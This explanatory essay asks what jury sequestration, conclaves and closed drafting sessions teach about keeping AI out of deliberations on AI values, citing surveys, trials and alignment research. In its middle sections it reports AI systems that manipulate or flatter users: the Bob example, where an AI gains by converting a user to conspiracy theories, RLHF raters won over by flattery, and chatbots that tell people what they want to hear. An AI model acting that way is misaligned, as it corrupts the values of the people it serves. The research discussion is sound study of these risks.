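# Jury sequestration, conclaves and other isolated deliberation as precedents for AI-free deliberation

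## What is isolated deliberation, and what would make it AI-free?

Isolated deliberation is group decision-making in which an institution temporarily cuts the members off from people and information outside the group. Courts have kept juries in hotels until they reached a verdict. Catholic cardinals elect a pope behind locked doors, in a meeting called a conclave, and the drafters of constitutions have often worked in closed session. Supervised exams and campaign bans before elections are partly similar, because an authority temporarily limits outside influence on people who have to make a judgment. But exam candidates do not deliberate together, and voters under a campaign ban carry on with their lives.

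In AI-free deliberation, participants do not use AI or receive AI-made material for a defined period. People who decide which values AI systems should serve might want to work this way. How much they can learn from older institutions, such as sequestered juries and conclaves, depends on what each one tries to block and when in a decision it does so.

### Three aims of closing the doors

Outside influence is information, argument or pressure that reaches deliberators from outside the approved process, such as a newspaper at breakfast or a call from a relative with strong opinions. Disclosure is information passing the other way, from the deliberators to the outside world. A closed institution may try to stop either. It may also use confinement to press the group to finish, since people who cannot go home until they agree have a reason to agree. One measure can serve more than one aim: taking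 away a member's phone blocks incoming news and outgoing leaks alike. The institutions differ in what they mainly want:

- Jury: sequestration means keeping a jury together under court supervision, usually in a hotel, during a trial or during deliberations. It aims to keep outside influence out.
- Conclave: the rules pursue all three aims, and locking the cardinals in began as a way to hurry them.
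- Drafting session: closed doors mainly prevent disclosure, so that members can bargain and change position unobserved.
- Supervised exam: invigilators keep outside help out. The clock forces an end, but no group has to agree.
- Silence period: for a legally fixed time before or during voting, the law bans campaigning. It aims to keep outside influence away from voters, and it does so by restraining the campaigners.

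Success at one aim is little evidence of success at the others. A drafting committee that never leaked may still have had members who dined with lobbyists every evening. The aims can also conflict. A court that suspects a juror of consulting a chatbot has to investigate within the rules that protect the secrecy of jurors' discussions, as National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) warns trial lawyers.

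### The stages of a decision

A collective decision usually passes through six stages:

1. People form views.
2. Someone chooses the participants.
3. Organisers, witnesses or experts supply information.
4. The participants deliberate.
5. They decide, by vote or by consensus.
6. Others ratify the result or carry it out.

A criminal trial includes all of them. Potential jurors arrive with opinions about crime and the police, and some have seen or heard pretrial publicity, the news and comment about a case that circulates before the trial. The judge and the lawyers question them and dismiss some. Witnesses testify, the jury retires and votes, and the judge passes sentence. Sequestration during deliberations covers only the arguing and the voting, while sequestration for the whole trial also covers the testimony. Neither covers the pretrial publicity. A conclave likewise covers deliberating and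 deciding, and a silence period begins when the campaign is nearly over.

How much the early stage that isolation doesn't cover matters depends on persistence, the share of a change in opinion that remains after a given time. If an article moves a reader 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 of those points remain a month later, persistence at one month is 40%. A week of isolation gives influence that fades in days time to wear off, but it does very little against influence that lasts for years.

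Courts have a second tool for the information stage, the closed record, which requires jurors to decide only on the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions. The court can therefore list what the jury may consider and treat everything else as contamination. Most other groups have no such list, and a group choosing values for an AI system would struggle to write one.

### What a group would be deciding

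A language model is an AI system that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers train or design an AI system to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for a data structure that developers can convert into an objective function, a score that training pushes the model to raise.

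Researchers disagree about what belongs in the target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes intentions, desires and values. An assistant could do what its user means or what is good for the user, and these differ when the user is misinformed, reasons badly or wants help with something harmful. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to be a place where two people can talk closely. Only the wish for closeness counts as a value, because the person cares about closeness for its own sake.

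Value deliberation is deliberation about what ought to matter or be pursued, rather than what is true or what happened. A jury mostly establishes what happened. A group deciding how a chatbot should respond to a woman considering an abortion can hear medical and legal evidence, but the evidence will not settle the question, and members will fall back on convictions they brought with them. The views members form before they meet therefore affect the outcome more than they do in a trial, and isolation usually doesn't cover that period.

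*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides specifying a target into three problems: a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (what people in fact want, and what an action will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target changes over time). Value deliberation addresses the normative problem. The dynamic problem makes isolation harder, because new groups have to meet later as the target changes, and their members will have lived with AI for longer.

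At least one method for producing an alignment target relies on a language model. In a trial with 500 Americans, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview participants about their values, then asked the participants which of two values was wiser in a given situation. One of their requirements is that a good target be robust, meaning that a resourceful third party should find it hard to influence. An interviewer chooses which answers to follow up, so a model in that role can affect the values it collects.

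### Four strengths of "AI-free"

"AI-free" can mean at least four things. In the table each row adds a requirement to the rows above it.

| Strength | What it rules out | Stage it protects | What organisers must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free table | AI in the room, including for notes, translation or moderation | Deliberating and deciding | The room and the devices in it |
| AI-free briefing | AI-made text in the material that participants receive | Supplying information | The origin of every document and testimony |
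| AI-free period | Any use of AI by participants from the first day to the last, evenings included | Everything between selection and decision | What participants do when nobody is with them |
| AI-free history | Any exposure to AI before the process began | Forming views | Participants' past lives |

No row covers the last stage, in which others carry out the result. No row could cover it for an alignment target, because the result goes into an AI system. In one common method, constitutional AI, developers give a short list of principles to a language model, and the model generates the comparisons they use to train the final system. Even if people write the principles without AI, a model interprets them when it generates the comparisons.

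The discussion itself is the easiest part to keep free of AI. Organisers provide no AI software and collect members' phones. They then lose the help of language models, which can translate live, summarise long submissions and draft a statement that most members might accept. Human staff can do the same work, but they cost money and take time.

An AI-free briefing takes more effort to prepare now than it would have in 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year before February 2023 and by 8.1 points a year after January 2025. Newspapers contain less AI text, but they are not free of it. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,507 articles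 from the summer of 2025 through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, it flagged 1.7%. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news, which is a problem for a briefing on values because opinion pieces are a natural source for one. The detector's makers are among the co-authors, and a detector can be wrong about any single article, but a rival product agreed with it on 88% of a test sample.

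Organisers cannot rely on labels to identify AI-written material. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI. Organisers could restrict the briefing to documents from before late 2022, or commission new ones from writers who vouch for how they worked. Speakers also need to vouch for how they prepared, since an expert can prepare spoken testimony with a chatbot. National Law Review advises lawyers to question every expert witness about the AI tools used to prepare a report.

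Whether a period is AI-free depends partly on what participants do at night and at weekends. A promise to stay off chatbots is not enough, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their ordinary results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 77% of US adults said they came across such summaries at least sometimes. The share who did so often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% a year earlier, though some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. A participant who looks up one unfamiliar word in the evening will quite likely read AI-made text without choosing to. The rule therefore has to cover search engines too, which makes it close to a ban on the internet.

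### Why an AI-free history is nearly out of reach

National Law Review reports that 50% of Americans had used AI chatbots in 2026, and 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center, which did the polling, puts the 2026 figure at 49% in *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The two years are not strictly comparable, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

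The 2026 number comes from a February survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of people under 30 to 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. About a quarter of all adults use a chatbot every day.

Other pollsters get higher numbers, partly because they ask different questions. YouGov (2026) also polled in February and found that 63% of Americans had used AI, though only 23% did so regularly. In a poll for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. SSRS (2026) put weekly use at 52% in February and 65% in May. Its February figure for weekly use is higher than Pew's figure for any use, so differences of a few points between polls aren't reliable.

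Figures from other countries are mostly a year older. Across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, the share of people who had ever used a standalone generative AI system rose from 40% to 61% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). In the European Union, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* gives 64% for people aged 16 to 24, 7% for those aged 65 to 74, and 18% for Romania as a whole. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

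On these numbers, about half of American adults and most Europeans could still have said they did not use a chatbot. But most people who have never opened one have seen AI-made text elsewhere. In the survey that Eddy reports, 4% of adults said they never saw AI summaries, another 4% did not use search engines and 9% were unsure. So at most 17% of American adults might have avoided AI summaries, and some of them will have read AI-made text in a local newspaper or on a web page without knowing it.

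People may also be exposed to AI through other people. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked how often speakers in unscripted podcasts used words that ChatGPT favours. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below that level, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed elevated. The same team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players described new pictures after three minutes of unrelated tasks, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

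*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests that language models are arguably changing the speech even of people who never use them. The podcast data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they do not separate speakers who use chatbots from speakers who do not. Picking up a word is also a much smaller change than picking up a value. The experiment does show that a little contact is enough to leave some trace.

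If organisers settled for people who say they do not use chatbots, the panel would be older and poorer than the public whose values it was supposed to express. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over are non-users, compared with a third of those under 30. By income, 59% of people with lower incomes are non-users, compared with 34% of those with upper incomes. The panel would also leave out most of the young people who will live longest with the result.

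Asking people about their exposure to AI is more realistic than excluding it. National Law Review recommends that lawyers ask prospective jurors directly about their use of generative AI. The organisers of a value deliberation could ask candidates the same question, then choose a group with roughly the same proportions of heavy users, light users and non-users as the population.

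## Why might people deciding what AI should value want to keep AI out?

The main reason is circularity. If AI systems help to form the values that developers then train AI systems to follow, a close match between the two proves little. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers take an alignment target from people's values, for example by convening a panel.
2. People form and express those values partly through AI. They ask chatbots for advice, read AI-written summaries and let language models draft what they write.
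3. The AI favours some values over others, because its maker chose them or as a by-product of training.
4. People's values move in that direction, and the developers collect the changed values for the next target.
5. The next AI system scores well against that target.

Suppose 40% of the public want a chatbot to give blunt advice on personal matters and 60% want it to be tactful. A developer releases a blunt chatbot. Two years later, 55% prefer blunt advice, and a representative panel recommends it. The developer can truthfully say that its chatbot follows the majority, even though only the public has changed.

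This can happen without anyone planning it, but an AI company could also cause it deliberately, or while trying to do good. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a change that makes assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If the training data had treated anger about policing as abusive more often than anger about taxes, the change might calm only the anger about policing. People outside the company would be unlikely to learn of the change or its effects.

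AI-free deliberation would keep AI from influencing people's values while they decide. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how strong the influence is and whether it is harmful.

### A worked example: Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy (the way of choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

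Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, Θ, to the ordinary model. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Anyone using this model must therefore choose which θ's reward function to score the AI's actions with, a choice the ordinary model doesn't require.

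In their main example, an AI system can at each step either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing is worth +100. The table shows the results for ten steps, assuming that doing nothing is always worth 0 to him.

| Who scores the ten steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing | What the AI should do |
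|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + (9 × 100) = +800 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = +1,000 | 0 | Show them |

Having Bob score each moment as he lives it resembles a recommender system that learns from clicks, because each click reflects the user at that moment. If Bob as he is at the end does all the scoring, the method is closer to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The raters judge after reading, so a model can get better ratings by flattering them or changing their minds.

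Scoring the AI by Bob's initial preferences can entrench them, even though it looks like the safest option. It is roughly what a developer does by consulting a panel once and then fixing the target. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks, the AI should, under this rule, keep showing him conspiracy theories and win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since he may repeat the preference that the AI gave him. A panel that meets without AI for two weeks, after its members have used AI for years, could have the same problem.

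The paper also proves a more general result about an AI that scores each moment by the reward function the person has at that moment. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, and the AI can permanently switch the person from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that looks only one step ahead.

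Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight rules they consider for what the AI should maximise. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the AI can do almost nothing. One of the eight uses the values a person would have developed if the AI had never acted. An AI-free panel can be seen as a practical attempt to find those values. But the rule gives up any improvement the AI could have brought about, and people's values can also go wrong without AI.

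The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also describes only one person, though its makers think it would extend to a society's combined preferences. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used the model to introduce the topic of changing preferences.

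### Christiano's proposal: let AI compete while people think

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wants to separate deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. People who have to compete adopt whatever beliefs help them win or whatever beliefs spread most easily, and they hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, and fears it will push human values in a direction people don't want.

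Pausing competition until people had finished thinking would mean halting war and also economic development, at least wherever that development gave someone a lasting advantage. Christiano thinks this would be difficult. Under decoupling, two rivals would instead each have an AI system compete for them, earning money and keeping its owner safe. The rivals could then think and talk at their own pace, protected from the competition. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems to use the accumulated resources for it.

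The plan needs AI that reliably tries to do what its owner intends, before the owner has worked out what to value. Christiano thinks that without such AI, the result could be worse than ordinary competition, because society would drift towards whatever goals the most capable systems pursue.

Like sequestration, decoupling protects people while they make up their minds. But it protects them from competition, and they may still consult an AI whose judgment they trust more than their own. It would also last much longer than a trial. Christiano had in mind ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he later conceded in a comment that this might be unrealistic.

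Persuasion is the hardest part to deal with, because people learn from each other and settle disagreements by talking, but can also manipulate each other that way. Christiano suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a while or agree on rules against manipulation, but expects the outcome to be messy. Timing is also a problem, because rivals have a reason to agree on fair terms while they don't yet know which of them will end up stronger. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, they will know who is stronger before they agree on anything.

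### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that well-meant AI is safe for human values. Machine learning systems make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are more reliable. People's values may lead them to sensible judgments only in familiar situations.

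On this view, an AI could corrupt its users' values while sincerely trying to help them. It could give people new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt, or offer entertainment they cannot resist. An AI that searches for what its users most want may, in effect, be searching for inputs that fool them. If users asked it for moral arguments, it could produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

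Dai expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence against it. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but Dai thinks it would badly damage a person's moral development.

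One objection to decoupling itself is that competition may keep groups reasonable. Dai points out that modern standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. A sheltered group would not face that pressure. Its standards could change at random, as fashions do, because people often express beliefs to show which side they are on. If the group then asked its AI systems to lock in its conclusions, any mistakes in them could become permanent.

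Christiano accepts part of this, writing in the original proposal that competition is a check on deliberation and that losing this check is frightening. In reply to Dai's questions, Christiano said there was little evidence for permanent backsliding of this kind. Dai did not claim direct evidence either, but pointed to decline that was already visible, such as friends who had become convinced of election conspiracy theories.

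Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a 10% loss from errors that the wisest living people could avoid, which competition might halve, and another 10% from harder errors that competition mostly wouldn't fix. These are personal estimates, not based on data. Both think the problem is neglected, and Christiano would address it by restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, so that a group couldn't make its mistakes irreversible.

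Sheltered people may also lack experience they need. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it himself. Christiano answers objections of this type by saying that people in protected conditions can choose to have an experience if they think it will improve their views. Protection then means that they control what comes in and when. A jury's closed record works differently, since the judge decides what the jurors hear.

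### What happens when AI helps people write

A panel that uses AI would probably use it for writing, and a slanted writing assistant may influence its users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. Those people were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to an attitude survey afterwards also shifted towards the assistant's side.

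*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument for abolishing the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote without it. The shift also appeared among participants who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

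The assistant also shifted people's views more than the same suggestions did as plain text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation: suggestions arrive while writers are still working out what they think, and they then put the AI's framing into their own words and connect it with their own experience. That study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but if the explanation is right, a panel member who drafts a statement with AI runs a greater risk of being swayed than one who reads an AI-written briefing.

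If a warning were enough to protect people, organisers could leave the software in the room. In the experiments with 2,582 people, warnings about the assistant's bias made no difference, either before or after the writing. Other studies found that warnings helped:

- *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a classification task. Warnings made people less likely to pick up the AI's systematic error. In the third experiment, though, the warning helped only once people were working alone, and they still followed bad advice while the AI was giving it.
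- *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party.

People may discount an adviser they consider a political opponent but see no reason to discount one whose suggestions look balanced. So organisers can't rely on a general warning about bias, and they could give a specific one only if they knew which way the model leans.

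All these assistants had a strong slant or instructions to persuade, and everyday assistants are usually milder. The experiments also measured opinions soon after the writing. Other experiments, on chatbot persuasion, have measured whether changes in opinion last.

AI can affect a group's written exchanges without changing any writer's mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of writers and of the writers' opinions. Panel members who read AI-polished submissions from the public could misjudge what people believe or how strongly they feel.

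### An interviewer that shapes the answers

Some projects use AI to find out what people think. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they built in 2026. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, records their views and then deliberates with other users' agents on their behalf.

Low and Duys noticed how much power this gives the interviewer. In one of their deliberations, about banning social media for people under 15, a parent leans towards a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer. Users can correct the record, but getting them to return to do this proved at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

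The platform's builders observed this without a controlled comparison, and a human interviewer could ask the same leading questions. But a hundred human interviewers would lead people in different directions, so some of their errors would cancel out, while a hundred copies of one model are more likely to lead everyone the same way. The chatbot interviews that Klingefjord and colleagues used carry the same risk.

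### DeliberationBench: ordinary chatbots as discussion partners

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested chatbots without giving them a side to argue. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, so the experiment was close to a deliberation about what AI should value.

They needed a standard for good influence and chose the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same poll again. Four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 supplied participants' opinions on 65 proposals before and after discussion. The proposals covered tax, benefits, voting, climate and chatbots, and one was that chatbots should be "predictable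 and inoffensive by default".

Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Some of that is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer when asked a question twice. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so talking to a chatbot wasn't enough to produce it.

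The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. After those conversations, opinions as a whole were slightly more spread out, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do, but did not test this.

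This is the most awkward evidence so far for anyone who wants to keep AI out of a value deliberation. Ten minutes with an ordinary chatbot pushed opinion in broadly the same direction as a carefully organised discussion among citizens. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that a similar result doesn't imply a similar cause. The citizens' discussion isn't a neutral standard either, because experts have to choose what goes into the briefing material. And because the similarity is a general tendency across 65 proposals, the chatbot could still push opinion the wrong way on any one of them. They say the most worrying cases would include pushes that benefit the company that made the model, and proposals about how chatbots should behave offer plenty of opportunity for that.

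The six models also influenced people in very similar ways, so a panel can't assume that using a competitor's chatbot will avoid one company's slant.

### Claude models helped to write Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved AI in drafting its current alignment target. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

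Anthropic's title page shows that Claude models took part. It lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Authorship is a bigger role than giving feedback, though it's unclear from the credit what the models contributed or how much of it survived. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks its staff and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external names and noticed that two were Catholic clergy: a parish priest with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and a bishop with a background in moral theology.

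Even the weakest form of AI-free deliberation, with no AI in the room, would have excluded the Claude models. There are good reasons to include them, since later models have to interpret the text and an existing model can show where it is ambiguous. But Anthropic had already trained those models towards its earlier idea of good values, so they may well have found that idea sensible. The drafters could partly guard against this by comparing the models' suggestions with the outside reviewers' comments. The safeguard would be stronger if readers could see which changes came from the models.

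### Influence is not always corruption

Parents, teachers, books and newspapers also shape people's values, and hardly anyone would trust a panel whose members had avoided them all. Some AI systems are meant to change people, and Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. They also point out that the mathematics of their Bob example fits stories in which the influence seems welcome. In one such story, running takes the place of the conspiracy theories. Bob hates his first run, comes to love running, and is glad that someone pushed him. The numbers are the same in both stories, so we can't use them to determine whether the AI has manipulated Bob or done him good.

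One of the eight rules, based on consent, permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after, rates the result at least as highly as having no AI at all. Bob's conspiracy theories fail this test, but so does his running, because he didn't want to run at the start. A rule this strict would also forbid a lot of good teaching. Hewitt and colleagues judge influence by comparing it with a process that people already accept. This standard is easier to satisfy, but it requires a recent deliberative poll on the same question.

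Older influences can be circular as well. A state runs schools, and the pupils grow up to vote on how the state should be run. Democracies tolerate this because the pupils also encounter parents, churches, foreign books and opposition newspapers, whose views conflict with the school's and with each other. AI differs mainly in degree. A few companies' models now help hundreds of millions of people to write, and the models that Hewitt and colleagues tested all pushed in much the same direction. Developers can also retrain a model on its users' reactions, whereas a book stays the same. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a small example of how people respond to a biased AI. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a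 third of the time, and working with the AI increased their bias.

The circularity argument is therefore strongest against AI that directly helps choose its own values, by interviewing the panel or drafting the panel's conclusions. It is a weaker reason to exclude a member who once learned some moral philosophy from a chatbot and has since argued about it with friends. Excluding that member would do little to protect the panel, which would lose someone who had thought about the question.

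## What did locking up juries achieve, and at what cost?

Judges first locked jurors up mainly to make them agree. Under English common law, jurors had to stay together until they reached a verdict. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that they had to go "without meat, drink, fire, or candle" unless the judge permitted it, and a New York court quoted the passage in *People v. Sheldon* (1898). If the jurors still disagreed when the judges were due in the next town, the judges could take them along in a cart, according to *Early Colorado Justice and the Straying Jury*.

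The same rule kept the two sides in a case away from the jurors, and that purpose remained after jurors no longer had to go hungry. According to a committee report published by the Department of Justice Canada, juries are sequestered today because of the risk of outside influence, "real or perceived".

In *Dietz v. Bouldin* (2016), the US Supreme Court described how far American practice has moved away from sequestering juries. A jury in Montana had awarded nothing to a man injured in a car crash, although the other driver had already accepted $10,136 in medical bills. The judge discharged the jurors, noticed the mistake within minutes and called them back. The Supreme Court allowed this by six votes to two. It held that courts no longer have to keep jurors away from the public, so the test is whether anything has prejudiced them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that "prejudice can come through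 a whisper or a byte" and that judges in civil cases who want to recall a jury should ask how long the jurors were out, whom they talked to and whether they looked at their phones.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, preferring the old fixed rule because prejudice is hard to detect. He also pointed out that parts of sequestration survive in ordinary trials. Jurors still may not talk to the parties or look for outside information, and they have a private room.

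### Canada requires it, and American judges rarely order it

A Canadian judge may let jurors go home during the trial, but not once they have retired to consider their verdict. Section 647 of the *Criminal Code* (1985), still in force in 2026, then puts them in the charge of a court officer, who must stop them from communicating with anyone else without permission.

Other countries with similar legal systems have dropped this requirement. England gave its judges the choice in 1994, and six Australian states have done the same. In New Zealand, jurors can separate after a day of deliberation unless the judge orders otherwise. New Zealand's Law Commission, which the Department of Justice Canada cites, had argued that someone determined to influence a jury might not wait until the end of the trial. It also thought jurors might agree to a verdict to avoid another night together. The Canadian committee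 recommended studying a change further.

In the United States, sequestration is mostly up to the judge. The law professor Jeff Welty writes in *Jury Sequestration* that Missouri requires it in death-penalty cases, and that he could not recall a single sequestered jury in North Carolina. Tom Munsterman of the National Center for State Courts told the Los Angeles Times in 1995 that he would be surprised to find 100 sequestered juries a year among 150,000 jury trials, or one in 1,500. A 2008 study put the share at 24%, but Welty suspects that it used an unusually broad definition of sequestration.

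Some judges choose partial sequestration, in which jurors sleep at home but the court keeps them together and away from the public during the trial day. In November 2026, a judge ordered it for the jurors who will decide whether the man convicted of the 2022 Tops supermarket shooting in Buffalo receives the death penalty (WKBW, *Tops mass shooting trial jurors to be partially sequestered, judge orders*, 2026).

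### A juror's day in the hotel

Much of what the public knows about life in sequestration comes from Southern California. Even there, veteran court watchers could remember only four sequestered juries in the 25 years before the murder trial of the former football star O.J. Simpson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Perks, Sequestration Is a Gilded Cage, Jurors Say* (1995). The table lists those four juries and the Simpson jury.

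| Trial | Time in isolation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Manson, murder (1970–71) | 8½ months | Publicity |
| Randy Kraft, serial murder (1989) | 2 weeks | Publicity |
| Police officers who beat Rodney King (1993) | 57 days | Jurors' safety |
| Attack on the truck driver Reginald Denny (1993) | 2 weeks | Harassment of jurors |
| O.J. Simpson, murder (1995) | 266 days | Publicity |

Jurors travelled between hotel and courthouse under guard. Officers cut every article about the case out of the morning newspaper. Jurors might see a film in the evening, though the King jurors could not watch *Beverly Hills Cop* in case it affected their view of the police. A marshal listened to phone calls on a second line and interrupted if anyone mentioned the case or the sequestration. Erik Rasmussen, a King juror, saw his wife for an hour each Sunday in a hotel conference room with a marshal present.

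The rules varied widely. Kraft's jurors made private phone calls, watched television and could shut the door when they had visitors. Simpson's jurors had three family visits a week, according to The Independent, but Law&Crime reported that they could not lock their rooms or take a walk alone.

Even strict filtering let some things through. Carolyn Walters, forewoman of the Denny jury, could tell how much attention the trial was getting from the size of the holes cut in her newspaper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Whose Trial Is It Anyway?*, bailiffs at the Manson trial rubbed kitchen cleanser on the bus windows to keep jurors from seeing headlines that President Nixon thought Manson guilty. Munsterman knew of one jury whose members resented their isolation so much that they built a television antenna from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes.

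### What happened when New York let deliberating jurors go home

Until 1995, New York was the only American state that required deliberating juries to be sequestered in every criminal case. Court officers had to keep the jurors together continuously, though a New York court held in a 1991 decision published by Leagle that a defendant could waive the rule.

The courts wanted to end the requirement. At their urging, the state legislature passed a temporary law that let judges decide whether to sequester the jury in all but the most serious cases, according to the court system's *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001). The law took effect in July 1995, was due to expire in March 1997, and required the courts to analyse the results.

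In March 1997 the courts found that the change had spared nearly 6,000 people from sequestration and saved the state nearly $2 million in about 20 months.

Compulsory sequestration had cost about $4 million a year in hotels, meals and staff overtime. The courts saved only part of that, because sequestration was still required in the most serious cases and judges could order it in others.

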